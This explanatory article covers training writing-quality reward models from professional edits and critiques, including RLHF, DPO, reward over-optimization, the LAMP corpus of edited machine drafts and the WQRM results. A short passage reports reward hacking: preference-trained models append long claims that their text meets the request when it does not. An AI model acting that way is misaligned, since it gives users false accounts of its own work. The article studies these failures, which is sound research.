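# Learning writing-quality rewards from editorial edits and written critique

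## Ratings, comparisons, edits and critiques as training signals

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a passage one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before release, its developers train it further on human judgments so that it answers questions and writes in ways people like. For most of these judgments, a reader gives a text a score or picks one of two texts. Editors and critics provide more information, because an editor replaces one phrase with another and a critic explains why a passage fails. Researchers working on writing-quality rewards try to turn these edits and critiques into training signals, and to measure whether the model then writes better than one trained on scores and choices alone.

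### From human judgments to a trained model

Researchers call the language model a policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. Here an action is a whole text. The notation π(y | x) means the probability that the model produces text y in response to prompt x. Training makes some texts more likely and others less likely.

The simplest way to do this is supervised fine-tuning. People or stronger models write good answers to a set of prompts, and training raises the probability of each token in those answers given the tokens before it. The method needs a finished, good text for every prompt, which for fiction means paying someone to write it. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) adds that this training gives the model one specific response to learn and no examples of what to avoid.

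Judging is easier than writing, so developers collect pairwise preferences: a reader sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A reward model then generalizes from many such choices to a score for any text. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y). To fit it, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired contests. If y_c is the text the reader chose and y_r the one the reader rejected, then

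$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)}+e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two texts with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training fits the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)) over the pairs.

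The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every text's score leaves all the predictions unchanged. A reward model fitted to comparisons can therefore rank drafts, but its scores have no fixed threshold above which a draft is good.

With a reward model in hand, developers can run reinforcement learning. The policy writes a text, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring texts likelier. Left alone, this process can pull the policy a long way from the fluent model it started as, so developers subtract a penalty for drift:

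$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here π_ref is the starting model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, D_KL, is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over texts that the current policy writes. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. A large β keeps the policy close to π_ref, and a small one lets it move further away to increase reward. In the usual set-up, the reward covers the entire response. If one clause spoils a good paragraph, the low score also counts against the good clauses, and it takes many samples to identify which part lowered the score.

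Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. The penalized objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · e^{r(x,y)/β}. Solving that expression for r gives β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), plus a term that depends only on the prompt and so cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Put the result into the Bradley-Terry formula, and a loss on the policy itself comes out:

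$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Training widens the gap in probability between the chosen and rejected texts, relative to the starting model, but it doesn't necessarily make the chosen text more likely. Lambert describes runs in which the probability of both texts falls, but falls further for the rejected one. This leaves open which other texts become more likely.

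In best-of-N selection, the model generates N candidates, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. This leaves the model itself unchanged, but developers can also fine-tune it on the selected outputs, which is called rejection sampling.

### Why the reward goes wrong, and why writing has no easy check

All these methods use a proxy reward, which is easier to obtain than the judgment developers care about. Over-optimization is training against the proxy past the point where the output stops improving in an expert's judgment. The proxy score keeps rising while quality levels off or drops. Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does worse at the same task on new ones. An over-optimized model does get better at the task it was given, but that task differs slightly from the one developers wanted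 it to learn.

Gao and colleagues measured the pattern in 2023 with a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. Gold reward rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and then declined. How far it is safe to go depends on how much preference data stands behind the proxy, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how. With M comparisons and a divergence budget K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

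$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

Drift beyond about log M brings no further gain and risks over-optimization. Because of the logarithm, going from 1,000 comparisons to 10,000 raises the ceiling by only about 15%. In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled up to 300,000 pairs, much smaller models learned from those labels, and the law fitted the results closely (R² of 97% to 99%). The prompts covered code, mathematics and other topics, and the labels came from a model with consistent preferences, so the constants may not carry over to fiction. Still, if each extra comparison adds so little, an expert's time might be better spent on another kind of feedback.

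In mathematics and programming, a program can compute the reward by comparing the final answer with the known one or running the code against its tests. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) places such tasks at one end of a spectrum and creative writing, which has no reference answer, at the other. Some requirements of a writing task can still be checked separately, though a story can meet them all and be dull. *RLMR* (2025) describes a training method that pairs a verifier for word limits, formatting and content restrictions with a reward model, fitted to human preferences, for literary quality.

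Asking which of two poems is better has no right answer, unlike asking who was president in a given year. Lambert illustrates this with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different chatbots. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), a paper on rewards for storytelling, notes that agreement between human judges of creative writing is low. This limits what any reward model can achieve. If readers split 70 to 30 over a pair of drafts, a model that always predicts the majority's preference will still be wrong about three readers in ten.

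Models can also exploit a reward in ways specific to writing. Jia and colleagues report that models trained on human preferences often append long explanations of how well their text meets the request, even when it does not. The reward model has learned to assign high scores to these explanations, and writing has no test suite to catch the error.

### One sentence, four signals

*Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) introduced the LAMP corpus of professionally edited machine drafts. An example from the paper shows what a reader's judgment can contain. The task is to describe dinners with one's father at a restaurant called Miyako's. In the machine's opening sentence, father and child step into the restaurant every other Thursday, "where the hum of conversation mingles with the clinking of chopsticks". A second draft opens with the narrator parking the car and walking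 a block to a quiet restaurant at noon. The two drafts and the edit in the table come from the paper; the rating, verdict and critique are invented for illustration.

| Signal | What the reader hands over |
|---|---|
| Rating, 1 to 10 | 4 |
| Comparison | The draft that opens with the parked car is better |
| Edit | Replace "the hum of conversation mingles with the clinking of chopsticks" with "we have our father-daughter dinner" |
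| Critique | "Any restaurant sounds like this. Say why these two people keep coming back." |

A ten-point rating carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and reaches that only if all ten scores are equally likely. A reader who gives only fives, sixes and sevens supplies at most about 1.6 bits. Ratings have the advantage over comparisons of being absolute, so two bad drafts can both get a 3. But a rating applies to the sentence as a whole, so the learner cannot tell which part of it lowered the score.

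The same ambiguity arises outside fiction. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent design test problems for other AI systems, with those systems' scores as one source of feedback. A low score could come from a hard problem, but also from a broken one, an impossible requirement or a faulty grader, so they added written critiques from a model acting as reviewer. In one critique, the reviewer identified the exact line of a file that leaked the answer.

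A comparison carries at most 1 bit of information, and less when the result is predictable. If the learner could already guess the winner nine times in ten, it carries about half a bit. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) find it surprising that reinforcement learning works as well as it does with so little information. A comparison also doesn't record the reason for the choice. The two Miyako's drafts differ in time of day, mood, how busy the restaurant is and nearly every word, and any of these could explain a preference for the draft with the parked car. Both drafts may also be bad. Chakrabarty and colleagues object that choosing between two undesirable outputs does nothing for alignment, and that annotators usually have no way to reject both. Some interfaces allow a tie, but the data don't show whether the tied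 drafts were good or bad.

An edit also shows where the fault is and one way to repair it. The opening sentence has 21 words, and so 231 possible runs of consecutive words. Marking one of them can convey up to 7.9 bits, even without the replacement text. The edit also implies a preference, since the edited version is presumably better than the original. Training on that preference alone uses only one bit per pair, but the bit is more useful because the two texts differ only where the editor changed them. The edit doesn't explain why the change was made. From this one, a learner could conclude that sentences should be shorter, that restaurants should be silent, or that a detail should be specific to these characters. A single edit can't settle which is right, though many together may.

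The critique gives the reason directly, and that reason also applies to other stock descriptions of a café or a harbour. It may include a remedy, as the second sentence of the invented critique does. Song and colleagues regard such feedback as a middle ground, richer than a score and easier to produce than a complete demonstration, because it can locate an error, name a broken constraint or suggest a fix. But a person or model still has to turn the critique into a better text. In imitation learning from language feedback (ILF), for example, a model revises its draft using the critique and then trains on the good revisions. Critiques can also be vague or wrong.

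The bit counts don't rank the signals by usefulness, because extra information helps only if the training method can use it and the annotators supply it consistently. Developers have long had richer labels than they used. Lambert recounts that early annotators at Anthropic marked their preference on an eight-point scale, which the researchers reduced to a simple choice between responses before training. Meta used the strength of preference in the reward model for Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at larger scale. Experiments are needed to show whether edits and critiques carry extra information that is consistent and usable in training.

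### Line edits and structural edits

Editors distinguish line edits from structural edits. A line edit changes wording or sentences within a passage, such as by cutting a cliché. A structural edit changes plot, pacing, order, character or point of view across passages, and publishers often call this developmental editing. Moving a murder from chapter nine to chapter two is a structural edit, even if the sentences describing it stay the same.

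Software has mostly supported small-scale revision. *Making the Write Connections* (Zhao, Masson et al., 2025) cites an earlier survey of academic writing tools, which found that automated help with revision was limited to words and sentences. Chakrabarty and colleagues likewise define an edit as a change to specific phrases, clauses or sentences within a larger text.

The Miyako's paragraph shows how line-level and structural judgments can conflict. Besides replacing the chopsticks, the editor added to the next sentence that the dinners had gone on for two years, "since my mother passed". This is plainly a good line edit because it gives the ritual a cause and the chef's silent nod some weight. But in a longer story, a structural editor might want the reader to spend ten pages wondering why only two people come to dinner. The paragraph alone doesn't contain enough information to choose between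 these judgments. The structural judgment is also hard to record as an edit pair. The smallest pair that captures it is two versions of a long stretch of the story, and if the rest of the text has to change to fit the moved disclosure, those versions may again differ in many ways at once.

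## What professional writers change in machine drafts

The Miyako edit is one of 8,035 in LAMP (Language model Authored, Manually Polished). Chakrabarty and colleagues built the dataset by having 18 professional writers edit 1,057 machine-written paragraphs and label the fault behind each change. A reward model trained on these edits learns the writers' taste, but it is also limited by which drafts they saw, which labels they could choose and how long they spent.

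### From a published paragraph to an edited draft

The researchers selected about 1,200 paragraphs of published human writing that made sense on their own. GPT-4o then turned each paragraph into an open question that the paragraph could have answered, a technique called instruction backtranslation. The researchers discarded questions that were badly formed or too specific, which left 1,057 instructions. Most of these (815) came from New Yorker fiction. The rest came from New York Times travel writing (110), food writing (83) and personal essays (19), and from the online advice column Dear Sugar (30).

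The writing instructions in LAMP omit much of the detail in the passages they were made from. In one New Yorker passage, a woman follows a crow into an older part of town, sees a man reading and an old Christmas tree in a corner, and feels secret and tremendous. The instruction made from it leaves out the woman and the crow, and asks for a vivid sunset scene that passes into night, with nature, urban surroundings and personal observations. A model has to invent every specific detail, so LAMP records what writers dislike in drafts made from brief, general instructions. Drafts written from a novelist's detailed outline might need different edits.

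Three models released in 2024 wrote the drafts: OpenAI's GPT-4o (393 paragraphs), Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (368) and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B (296). The prompt specified 10 to 15 sentences in the style of the original publication. It also included instructions to be original, to avoid clichés and ornamental language, and to aim for nuance, simplicity and subtext. The drafts averaged 205 words. The models had been instructed to avoid many of the faults that the writers later marked.

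Before collecting edits at scale, the researchers needed a list of faults. They recruited eight writers who held or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual American graduate degree in creative writing. Each writer edited 25 drafts, highlighting weak spans, rewriting them and labelling the faults in their own words. This produced about 1,600 edits on 200 paragraphs and 50 labels, many of which meant much the same thing, such as "Show don't tell" and "Unnecessary because implied". Two of the researchers grouped the labels independently, then discussed and merged their groups into seven categories. They kept a category only if at least four of the eight writers had used a label in it. Only 5% of the labels fell outside the seven, but this rule favours faults that many trained writers notice over those that one unusually attentive reader might catch.

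The main study took two and a half months. Eighteen writers, three of them from the first study, assigned each edit to one of the seven categories or to "Other", which they used ten times. When asked by email afterwards, they all agreed that the list was complete. This suggests that the list covers line edits well, but writers trained on seven labels, including one as broad as awkward phrasing, had little reason to look for more. The interface accepted only a selected span, its replacement and a category, and no category covered structure beyond the sentence. It logged the edits in order, so each paragraph has a full edit trace as well as an edit pair.

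The writers worked in batches of 25 paragraphs, which typically took three hours and paid $100. That is about seven minutes and $4 per paragraph, or roughly 50 cents per edit, and about $4,200 in writers' fees for the whole corpus. Seven minutes is a short time to read 200 words, find and repair seven or eight faults, and score the result. Chakrabarty and colleagues warn that fatigue and dull material may have made later edits less thoughtful. Five of the 18 writers edited 598 of the paragraphs, or 57%.

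The reported size of the LAMP corpus differs between publications. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025), in which the same researchers train reward models on LAMP, reports 1,282 pairs of drafts and edited versions, 225 more than the 1,057 reported elsewhere. Its main text doesn't explain the difference. Three writers each edited the same 50 paragraphs, but counting all of those versions separately would bring the total only to 1,157.

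### The seven faults

The table gives an example edit from the corpus for each category. The percentages are shares of all edits, and the three categories without a figure together make up the remaining 17%.

| Fault | What the writer objects to | Draft | Edited version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awkward word choice and phrasing (28%) | Imprecise or misused words, unclear pronouns, too much passive voice | "the sky seemed to hover" | "the sky hovered" |
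| Poor sentence structure (20%) | Run-on sentences, missing transitions, several thoughts forced into one sentence | "I'm struck by the sense of stillness that pervades the space" | "A sense of stillness pervades the garden-facing room" |
| Unnecessary or redundant exposition (18%) | Repetition, or explanation of what the reader can infer | "comfort against the chill, each bite narrating a history of resilience and hope" | "comfort against the chill" |
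| Cliché (17%) | Phrases and images worn out by use | "like the lines on a well-worn map" | "like creases in an old pocket map" |
| Purple prose | Ornate language that draws attention to itself | "stir anything beyond the melting pot of their weekly card game" | "disrupt the routine of their weekly card game" |
| Lack of specificity and detail | Generalities where the reader needs a person, place or thing | "too tired from long days at work" | "lying like blanched spinach in her IKEA bed" |
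| Tense inconsistency | Unintended shifts between past, present and future | "The first snowflakes began to drift down" | "The first snowflakes drifted down" |

Some of these edits are debatable. The image of creases in a pocket map is only a little fresher than that of lines on a worn one. "Began to drift" and "drifted" are both in the past tense, so the snowflake edit removes a weak verb but doesn't correct a tense shift. The spinach is specific, but another editor might have cut it. A model trained on the corpus learns from all of these edits as examples of improvement.

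The writers made similar kinds of edits, in similar proportions, to drafts from all three models. GPT-4o produced somewhat more purple prose and Llama somewhat more redundant exposition, but their quality ratings did not differ significantly. On a ten-point scale, fiction drafts averaged 4.5 for all three models, and non-fiction drafts averaged 5.0 to 5.2. The word "unspoken" appeared in about 15% of drafts, and phrases such as "hung in the air" recurred across all three models.

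Chakrabarty and colleagues also tagged every word with its part of speech and looked for recurring sequences of tags. One sequence matched "a mix of pride and", "a sense of wonder and" and "a pang of nostalgia and". The published paragraphs didn't contain it, and the writers edited 54% of its occurrences in the drafts. The researchers suggest that the models share training data, or that one was trained on another's output.

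This comparison with the published paragraphs is the study's only human baseline. The writers were not given unmarked published prose among the drafts, so we don't know how much of it they would have changed. The eight writers in the first study knew that a machine had written the drafts, which may have led them to find more wrong. Several writers said that machine text needed more editing than human text, and one, a magazine editor, remarked on how much cliché it contained. But the shares in the table cover only edits to machine drafts, and unsolicited human submissions might produce a similar distribution with fewer edits in total.

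### What the edits change

The researchers classed 74% of the edits as replacements, 18% as deletions and 8% as insertions. These figures depend on a cut-off of 40 characters. An edit counts as a deletion if it adds nothing or shortens the text by at least that much, and as an insertion if it removes nothing or lengthens the text by at least that much. In one paragraph, a woman's eyes "communicated a haunting mix of sadness and knowing, as if she held" the weight of forgotten secrets. The writer replaced the quoted words with "conveyed", which counts as a deletion although it supplies a new verb. Even allowing for this, writers rarely added much, and most of them repaired or trimmed the model's text.

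To estimate how often edits changed the meaning, Chakrabarty and colleagues used BERTScore to compare each replaced or expanded span with its new version. BERTScore uses a language model to convert the words of two texts into vectors, or lists of numbers, and measures how closely they match. The researchers classed an edit as meaning-preserving if it scored above 0.6. Of the 6,468 edits that weren't deletions, 70% did, which is about 56% of all edits in the corpus. They chose 0.6 after reading 100 edits and describe the threshold as fuzzy. Scores cluster around 0.6 and 0.75, so a small change in the threshold would reclassify many edits.

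For fiction, the more interesting edits add facts that a model couldn't infer from the draft. In one draft, the narrator got "a brief reprieve from the unsaid words that floated between them". The writer instead gave her time to think of what to say, and added the reason she needed it: "She hadn't told them her boyfriend was black." The writer invented this fact, and it gives the scene a conflict. A reward model can learn from such an edit that concrete secrets are better than unsaid words. A writing model that learns to copy the edit has a harder task, because it must invent a fact that suits a different story.

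### Three writers, one paragraph

Most of the paragraphs were each edited by only one writer, so the researchers measured agreement on the 50 that three writers edited independently. The three writers averaged 9.4, 6.0 and 6.3 edits per paragraph. The researchers compared where these edits fell using span precision, the share of the characters marked by one person that another person also marked. If one writer marks 85 characters and another also marks 58 of them, precision is 58/85, or 0.68. Among the three writers, it averaged 0.57.

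Chakrabarty and colleagues call this moderately significant agreement, but the number is hard to judge without a chance level. Marking spans at random would give an average precision equal to the fraction of the paragraph the other writer had marked. A precision of 0.57 is therefore far above chance if writers mark a fifth of the text and barely above it if they mark half, and the paper doesn't give that fraction. Language models prompted to find faults in the same way reached 0.46, which suggests that a fair amount of the human agreement is easy to achieve.

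Agreement drops to 0.23 when the writers must also choose the same category. Where two writers marked the same text, they gave it the same label about 40% of the time (0.23/0.57). Two people assigning labels at random in the corpus-wide proportions would match about 20% of the time. So the labels carry information, but they would be noisy training data for a model that predicts them.

All three writers objected to the phrase "the numbers glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle" in one draft. Two called it a cliché and the third called it redundant exposition. Both labels fit, since a stock simile often tells readers what they already know. Their edits had little in common. One wrote "The numbers stared back", another had the numbers barreling over one another as they raced upwards, and the third cut the phrase.

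A researcher could treat these differences between editors as noise, on the assumption that a paragraph has certain faults and each editor finds some and misses others, especially when tired or hurried. The researcher would then have several people edit every paragraph, give more weight to spans that more than one of them marked, and merge labels that they cannot tell apart. This is affordable at $4 a paragraph and would make the data more reliable, but the corpus would have to be smaller or cost more.

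Chakrabarty and colleagues lean towards the other reading, that writers legitimately differ in taste. They welcome the variety because it may keep machine-assisted prose from converging on a single style. The riddle simile supports this reading, because each of the three repairs is defensible and a compromise between them would probably be worse than any. The writers also had recognizable habits, with five mainly replacing text and six others deleting more often. If taste explains most of the disagreement, pooling the edits discards information. A better corpus would record who made each edit so that a model could learn editors' preferences separately.

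Having the same writers edit the same paragraphs again some weeks later would help to separate noise from differences in taste. Noisy editors would contradict their own earlier choices, while editors with different tastes would repeat theirs and still disagree with their colleagues. The study reports no such repeat. Both explanations are probably true in part, with noise affecting the labels more and taste affecting the rewrites more.

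The 18 writers were also a narrow group, all aged 26 to 35 and all either graduates of MFA programmes or still enrolled in one. One who objected to "seem to" before a verb said it was "something many writing teachers have told me to avoid". Any agreement among them may come partly from similar training, and editors of thrillers or romance could well mark different lines.

### How far to trust the ratings

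After editing a paragraph, each writer scored the original and the edited version from 1 to 10. The raw scores were not comparable. One writer's median for the unedited drafts was 7 and another's was 2, which reflects different standards more than different drafts. The researchers therefore subtracted each writer's mean score, divided by that writer's standard deviation and stretched the results back to a ten-point scale:

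$$z = \frac{s-\mu_w}{\sigma_w},$$

where s is the raw score and μ_w and σ_w are the mean and standard deviation of writer w's scores. A harsh writer's 4 may then count for as much as a generous writer's 8. The correction assumes that all the writers received equally good drafts on average. This is plausible for someone who edited more than 100, and less so for those who edited a single batch.

Normalizing the scores cannot correct for writers' bias toward their own work. Each writer scored the final version just after editing it, and the researchers had introduced the scores partly to motivate writers by showing them their own improvement. In an example from the reward-model paper, a paragraph about waiting for a phone call in a rainstorm rises from 3.3 to 7.0 after editing. The edit plausibly improved the paragraph, but no one else confirmed the size of the gain.

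Lower-rated drafts received more edits, with an average of 10.2 for drafts rated 2 and 2.4 for drafts rated 10. Chakrabarty and colleagues also calculated each paragraph's edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the draft into the edited version. Its correlation with the initial rating was −0.31, which accounts for only about 10% of the variation in editing. The rest partly reflects differences between heavy and light editors, and partly that cutting one dull sentence changes more characters than replacing five bad words. The amount of editing is therefore a poor substitute for a judgment of quality.

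Drafts that writers rated higher had fewer clichés and less awkward phrasing, but they received roughly as many edits for redundant exposition and missing detail as lower-rated drafts. A reward that mainly penalizes stock phrases would not address these last two faults.

The corpus's most basic assumption, that the edited version is better, is also its best supported. Twelve of the writers ranked versions of 200 paragraphs they had not edited, without knowing how the versions differed. Each set contained the original draft, a colleague's edit and an automatically revised version, and was ranked by three writers. They put the human edit first 65% of the time and the original last 60% of the time. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.505 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). The judges were not independent, since they had learned the same list of faults as the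 editors, but the rankings do show that writers usually like each other's edits, even though they would often have marked different words.

### Whether newer models make the same mistakes

All these figures describe models from 2024, and the share of each fault may have changed since. Greater ability in other areas doesn't guarantee better prose. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite OpenAI's own tests of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. People in those tests did not significantly prefer o1 to GPT-4o for personal writing or editing.

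Chakrabarty and colleagues later used a reward model trained on LAMP to score several models from early 2025, including GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With prompts of about 30 words, the models they tested had median scores between 4.8 and 6.6 out of 10. With detailed prompts of 150 to 200 words, the newest reached about 7.0, while MFA students writing from the same details scored 8.6. More content in the prompt evidently helps, which fits the suspicion that LAMP's thin briefs account for some of the missing detail.

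The gap between machines and students is harder to interpret because, before this test, the researchers had added 180 paragraphs by professional and student writers to the training data and assigned them scores of 10 or 7.5. The reward model had therefore learned to rate such writing highly. The scores also don't show whether the newer models still rely on clichés and over-explanation or have habits that the 2024 drafts lacked. To find out, writers would have to edit the newer models' drafts and label the faults they find, which takes about seven minutes a paragraph.

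## Turning edit pairs into a reward model

Professional editing is too slow and expensive to provide feedback on every draft a model writes during training. Chakrabarty and colleagues therefore used LAMP to train the Writing Quality Reward Model (WQRM), a family of models that score a paragraph or pick the better of two. The models learn from whole paragraphs, using the draft, the edited version and the writer's scores for both. Training does not use the marked spans or fault labels, so a model has to infer from many pairs which differences made the edited versions better.

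### From one edit pair to four training points

The researchers used 1,000 of LAMP's 1,282 pairs for training, 67 for choosing settings such as the learning rate, and 215 for testing. Each training pair supplies up to four training points. The table shows them for the rainstorm paragraph.

| Type | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | Draft, then edited version | 2 (the second is better) |
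| Pairwise | Edited version, then draft | 1 (the first is better) |
| Scalar | Draft alone | 3.3 |
| Scalar | Edited version alone | 7.0 |

The 1,000 training pairs yield 2,000 pairwise data points and 2,000 scalar ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained one model on the pairwise data (P), one on the scalar data (R), and one on all 4,000 points (PR).

The two pairwise points record the same judgment in opposite orders, so the model can't do well by always choosing the second paragraph. The scalar points add information about how poor the draft was and how much the edit helped, but they also introduce the bias of writers grading their own work.

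### A small encoder and a large generator

The researchers tried two kinds of model. The smaller is ModernBERT-Large, an encoder with about 400 million parameters. An encoder reads a whole passage at once and turns each token into a vector, rather than generating text. WQRM pools the final vectors of all the tokens in a paragraph into one vector, v.

To produce a score, a regression head multiplies v by learned weights and squeezes the result into the range from 1 to 10. Training minimizes the squared difference from the writer's score s:

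$$\hat{s} = 1 + 9\,\sigma(w\cdot v + b), \qquad \mathcal{L}_R = (\hat{s}-s)^2.$$

If the model gives the rainstorm draft 4.3 instead of 3.3, the loss is 1. If it gives 5.3, the loss is 4.

To compare two paragraphs, the encoder reads them together with a separator between them, and produces a vector for each. The model then computes the cosine of the angle between the vectors,

$$\cos(v_1,v_2)=\frac{v_1\cdot v_2}{\lVert v_1\rVert\,\lVert v_2\rVert},$$

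and a cross-entropy loss trains this value to indicate which paragraph is better. The cosine has no weights of its own, and it stays the same if v₁ and v₂ trade places. It can identify a winner only because the encoder reads both paragraphs at once, so that each vector also depends on the other paragraph and on which came first. Training can then push the two vectors together in one order and apart in the other. Swapping two texts always reverses a Bradley-Terry model's prediction. The cosine design gives no such guarantee, which is another reason to train on both orders.

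The encoder sees only the paragraphs, without the instruction that prompted them. It can't penalize a well-written answer to the wrong request.

The larger model is Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. It outputs its answer as text, either "1" or "2" for a comparison or a whole number from 1 to 10 for a score. The researchers trained it by supervised fine-tuning, which suits comparisons better than scores because the loss depends only on how much probability the model gives to the right number. If the right score is 7, the loss is the same whether the model puts the remaining probability on 6 or on 1. The researchers updated every weight of the encoder, but for Llama they used QLoRA, which needs less memory because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

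A generative model can also use reasons, but LAMP has none beyond its seven labels. Chakrabarty and colleagues collected five example rationales from two professional writers, who either compared two paragraphs or assessed one, quoting the text as evidence. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write rationales for the training data using these examples. One criticizes a draft for describing a mother's recovery as "a delicate bloom unfurling in the wake of a harsh winter" and praises the plainer edited version. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had also written about a third of LAMP's drafts, so some of these rationales criticize its own prose.

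The researchers trained some Llama models to give the verdict from an input that included the rationale, and trained others to write both the rationale and the verdict. Neither kind received a rationale when tested.

### Five sets of paired texts

To test WQRM, Chakrabarty and colleagues assembled the Writing Quality Benchmark (WQ), which contains 4,729 judgments from five sources. A model picks the better of two texts, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

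| Set | Texts compared | Basis for the label | Words per text | Judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art or Artifice | A New Yorker story and three machine stories from the same prompt | Rankings by three experts | 1,500–2,500 | 144 |
| LAMP-test | A machine draft, an automatic revision and a human edit | Rankings by three professional writers | 200–400 | 1,206 |
| Style Mimic | A paragraph by a prize-winning author and an MFA student's imitation | Assumed: the author's is better | 200–400 | 300 |
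| Synthetic Mirror | An author's paragraph and a machine paragraph with the same content | Assumed: the author's is better | 200–400 | 1,120 |
| LM Arena | Two chatbot answers to a creative-writing request | Votes by visitors to a public website | 100–2,000 | 1,959 |

Every pair outside LM Arena appears twice, once in each order, so the benchmark contains 3,344 different pairs. Art or Artifice has only 72, all from 12 prompts.

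For Synthetic Mirror, a language model summarized the plot, tone and style of 280 New Yorker paragraphs by writers such as Alice Munro and Jhumpa Lahiri. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then each wrote a new paragraph from every summary. For Style Mimic, 28 MFA students read 20 samples of an author's work and a description of the style, then tried to recreate one of the author's paragraphs from its content. In the paper's example, Cheryl Strayed calls her dying mother's eyes "the bluest thing in the room, perhaps in all of Duluth", and the student compares them to a frozen lake.

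The researchers count both sets as expert judgments, but no expert compared the texts. They assumed that the famous author wrote the better paragraph. This is usually reasonable when the other paragraph is by GPT-4o. It is less certain when the other paragraph is by a trained writer, and some readers would surely prefer a student's version to the original. These assumed labels make up 30% of the benchmark.

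### Results in early 2025

The table gives the percentage of correct choices. The overall figure is the plain average of the five sets. The last column, calculated from the published results, leaves out Synthetic Mirror. Pangram is a commercial detector of AI-written text, and Skywork is a general reward model trained to judge chatbot answers.

| Model | Synthetic Mirror | Art or Artifice | LAMP-test | Style Mimic | LM Arena | Overall | Without Synthetic Mirror |
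|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WQRM encoder, PR | 99.8 | 80.6 | 72.6 | 67.3 | 51.0 | **74.3** | 67.9 |
| WQRM encoder, R | 100.0 | 80.6 | 76.1 | 59.3 | 51.0 | 73.4 | 66.8 |
| WQRM Llama, P, rationale in input | 100.0 | 80.5 | 74.9 | 43.0 | 52.8 | 70.2 | 62.8 |
| WQRM encoder, P | 99.5 | 54.2 | 71.2 | 67.0 | 46.8 | 67.7 | 59.8 |
| Pangram | 100.0 | 72.6 | 56.5 | 47.3 | 48.4 | 65.0 | 56.2 |
| o3 | 67.7 | 85.4 | 41.4 | 67.5 | 59.6 | 64.3 | 63.5 |
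| Skywork | 90.3 | 68.1 | 54.2 | 34.0 | 55.8 | 60.5 | 53.0 |
| WQRM Llama, P | 88.1 | 45.1 | 71.7 | 35.6 | 47.7 | 57.6 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4o, five examples | 39.5 | 68.8 | 40.3 | 67.3 | 55.5 | 54.3 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4o | 7.5 | 56.2 | 37.8 | 47.7 | 55.4 | 40.9 | 49.3 |

GPT-4o's poor result comes mostly from Synthetic Mirror, where it picked the machine's paragraph 92.5% of the time. It could evidently distinguish the two kinds of text, since reversing all its choices would give 92.5% accuracy. Chakrabarty and colleagues show a similar case in which a language model picks a machine-written restaurant scene over one by Annie Ernaux, the 2022 Nobel laureate, with output that cites the machine version's emotional depth as a strength. Five worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-4o's overall score by 13 points, and more examples didn't help.

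General models also did badly on LAMP-test. GPT-4o and o3 were right only about 40% of the time, so they disagreed with the professional writers' ranking more often than they agreed with it.

The baselines that WQRM beats date from early 2025 and are now several generations old. Nobody appears to have published full WQ results for newer general models. *EnGRICH* (2026), a paper on training reward models with human critiques, uses only the LM Arena pairs.

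Among the encoders, the scalar model nearly matched the combined one. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that scores and comparisons complement each other, but the combined model's advantage comes entirely from Style Mimic, which has 150 pairs, and it did slightly worse than the scalar model on LAMP-test. The benefit of the scores is clearer, since adding them to the comparisons raised accuracy on Art or Artifice from 54.2% to 80.6%. A model that scores each text separately may handle long stories better than one that processes two at once.

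### Better writing or less machine-like writing

WQRM's advantage over o3 is specific to the kinds of text it learned from, and its 74.3% average depends heavily on how the five sets are combined. Without Synthetic Mirror, where WQRM is almost always right, its average drops to 67.9% and its lead over o3 shrinks from 10 points to about 4. LAMP-test also favours WQRM, since its texts and judgments come from the same corpus as the training data. Without either set, o3 leads by 70.8% to 66.3%. Counting every judgment equally across all five sets widens WQRM's lead, to 70.0% against 58.2%, because LAMP-test and Synthetic Mirror are large.

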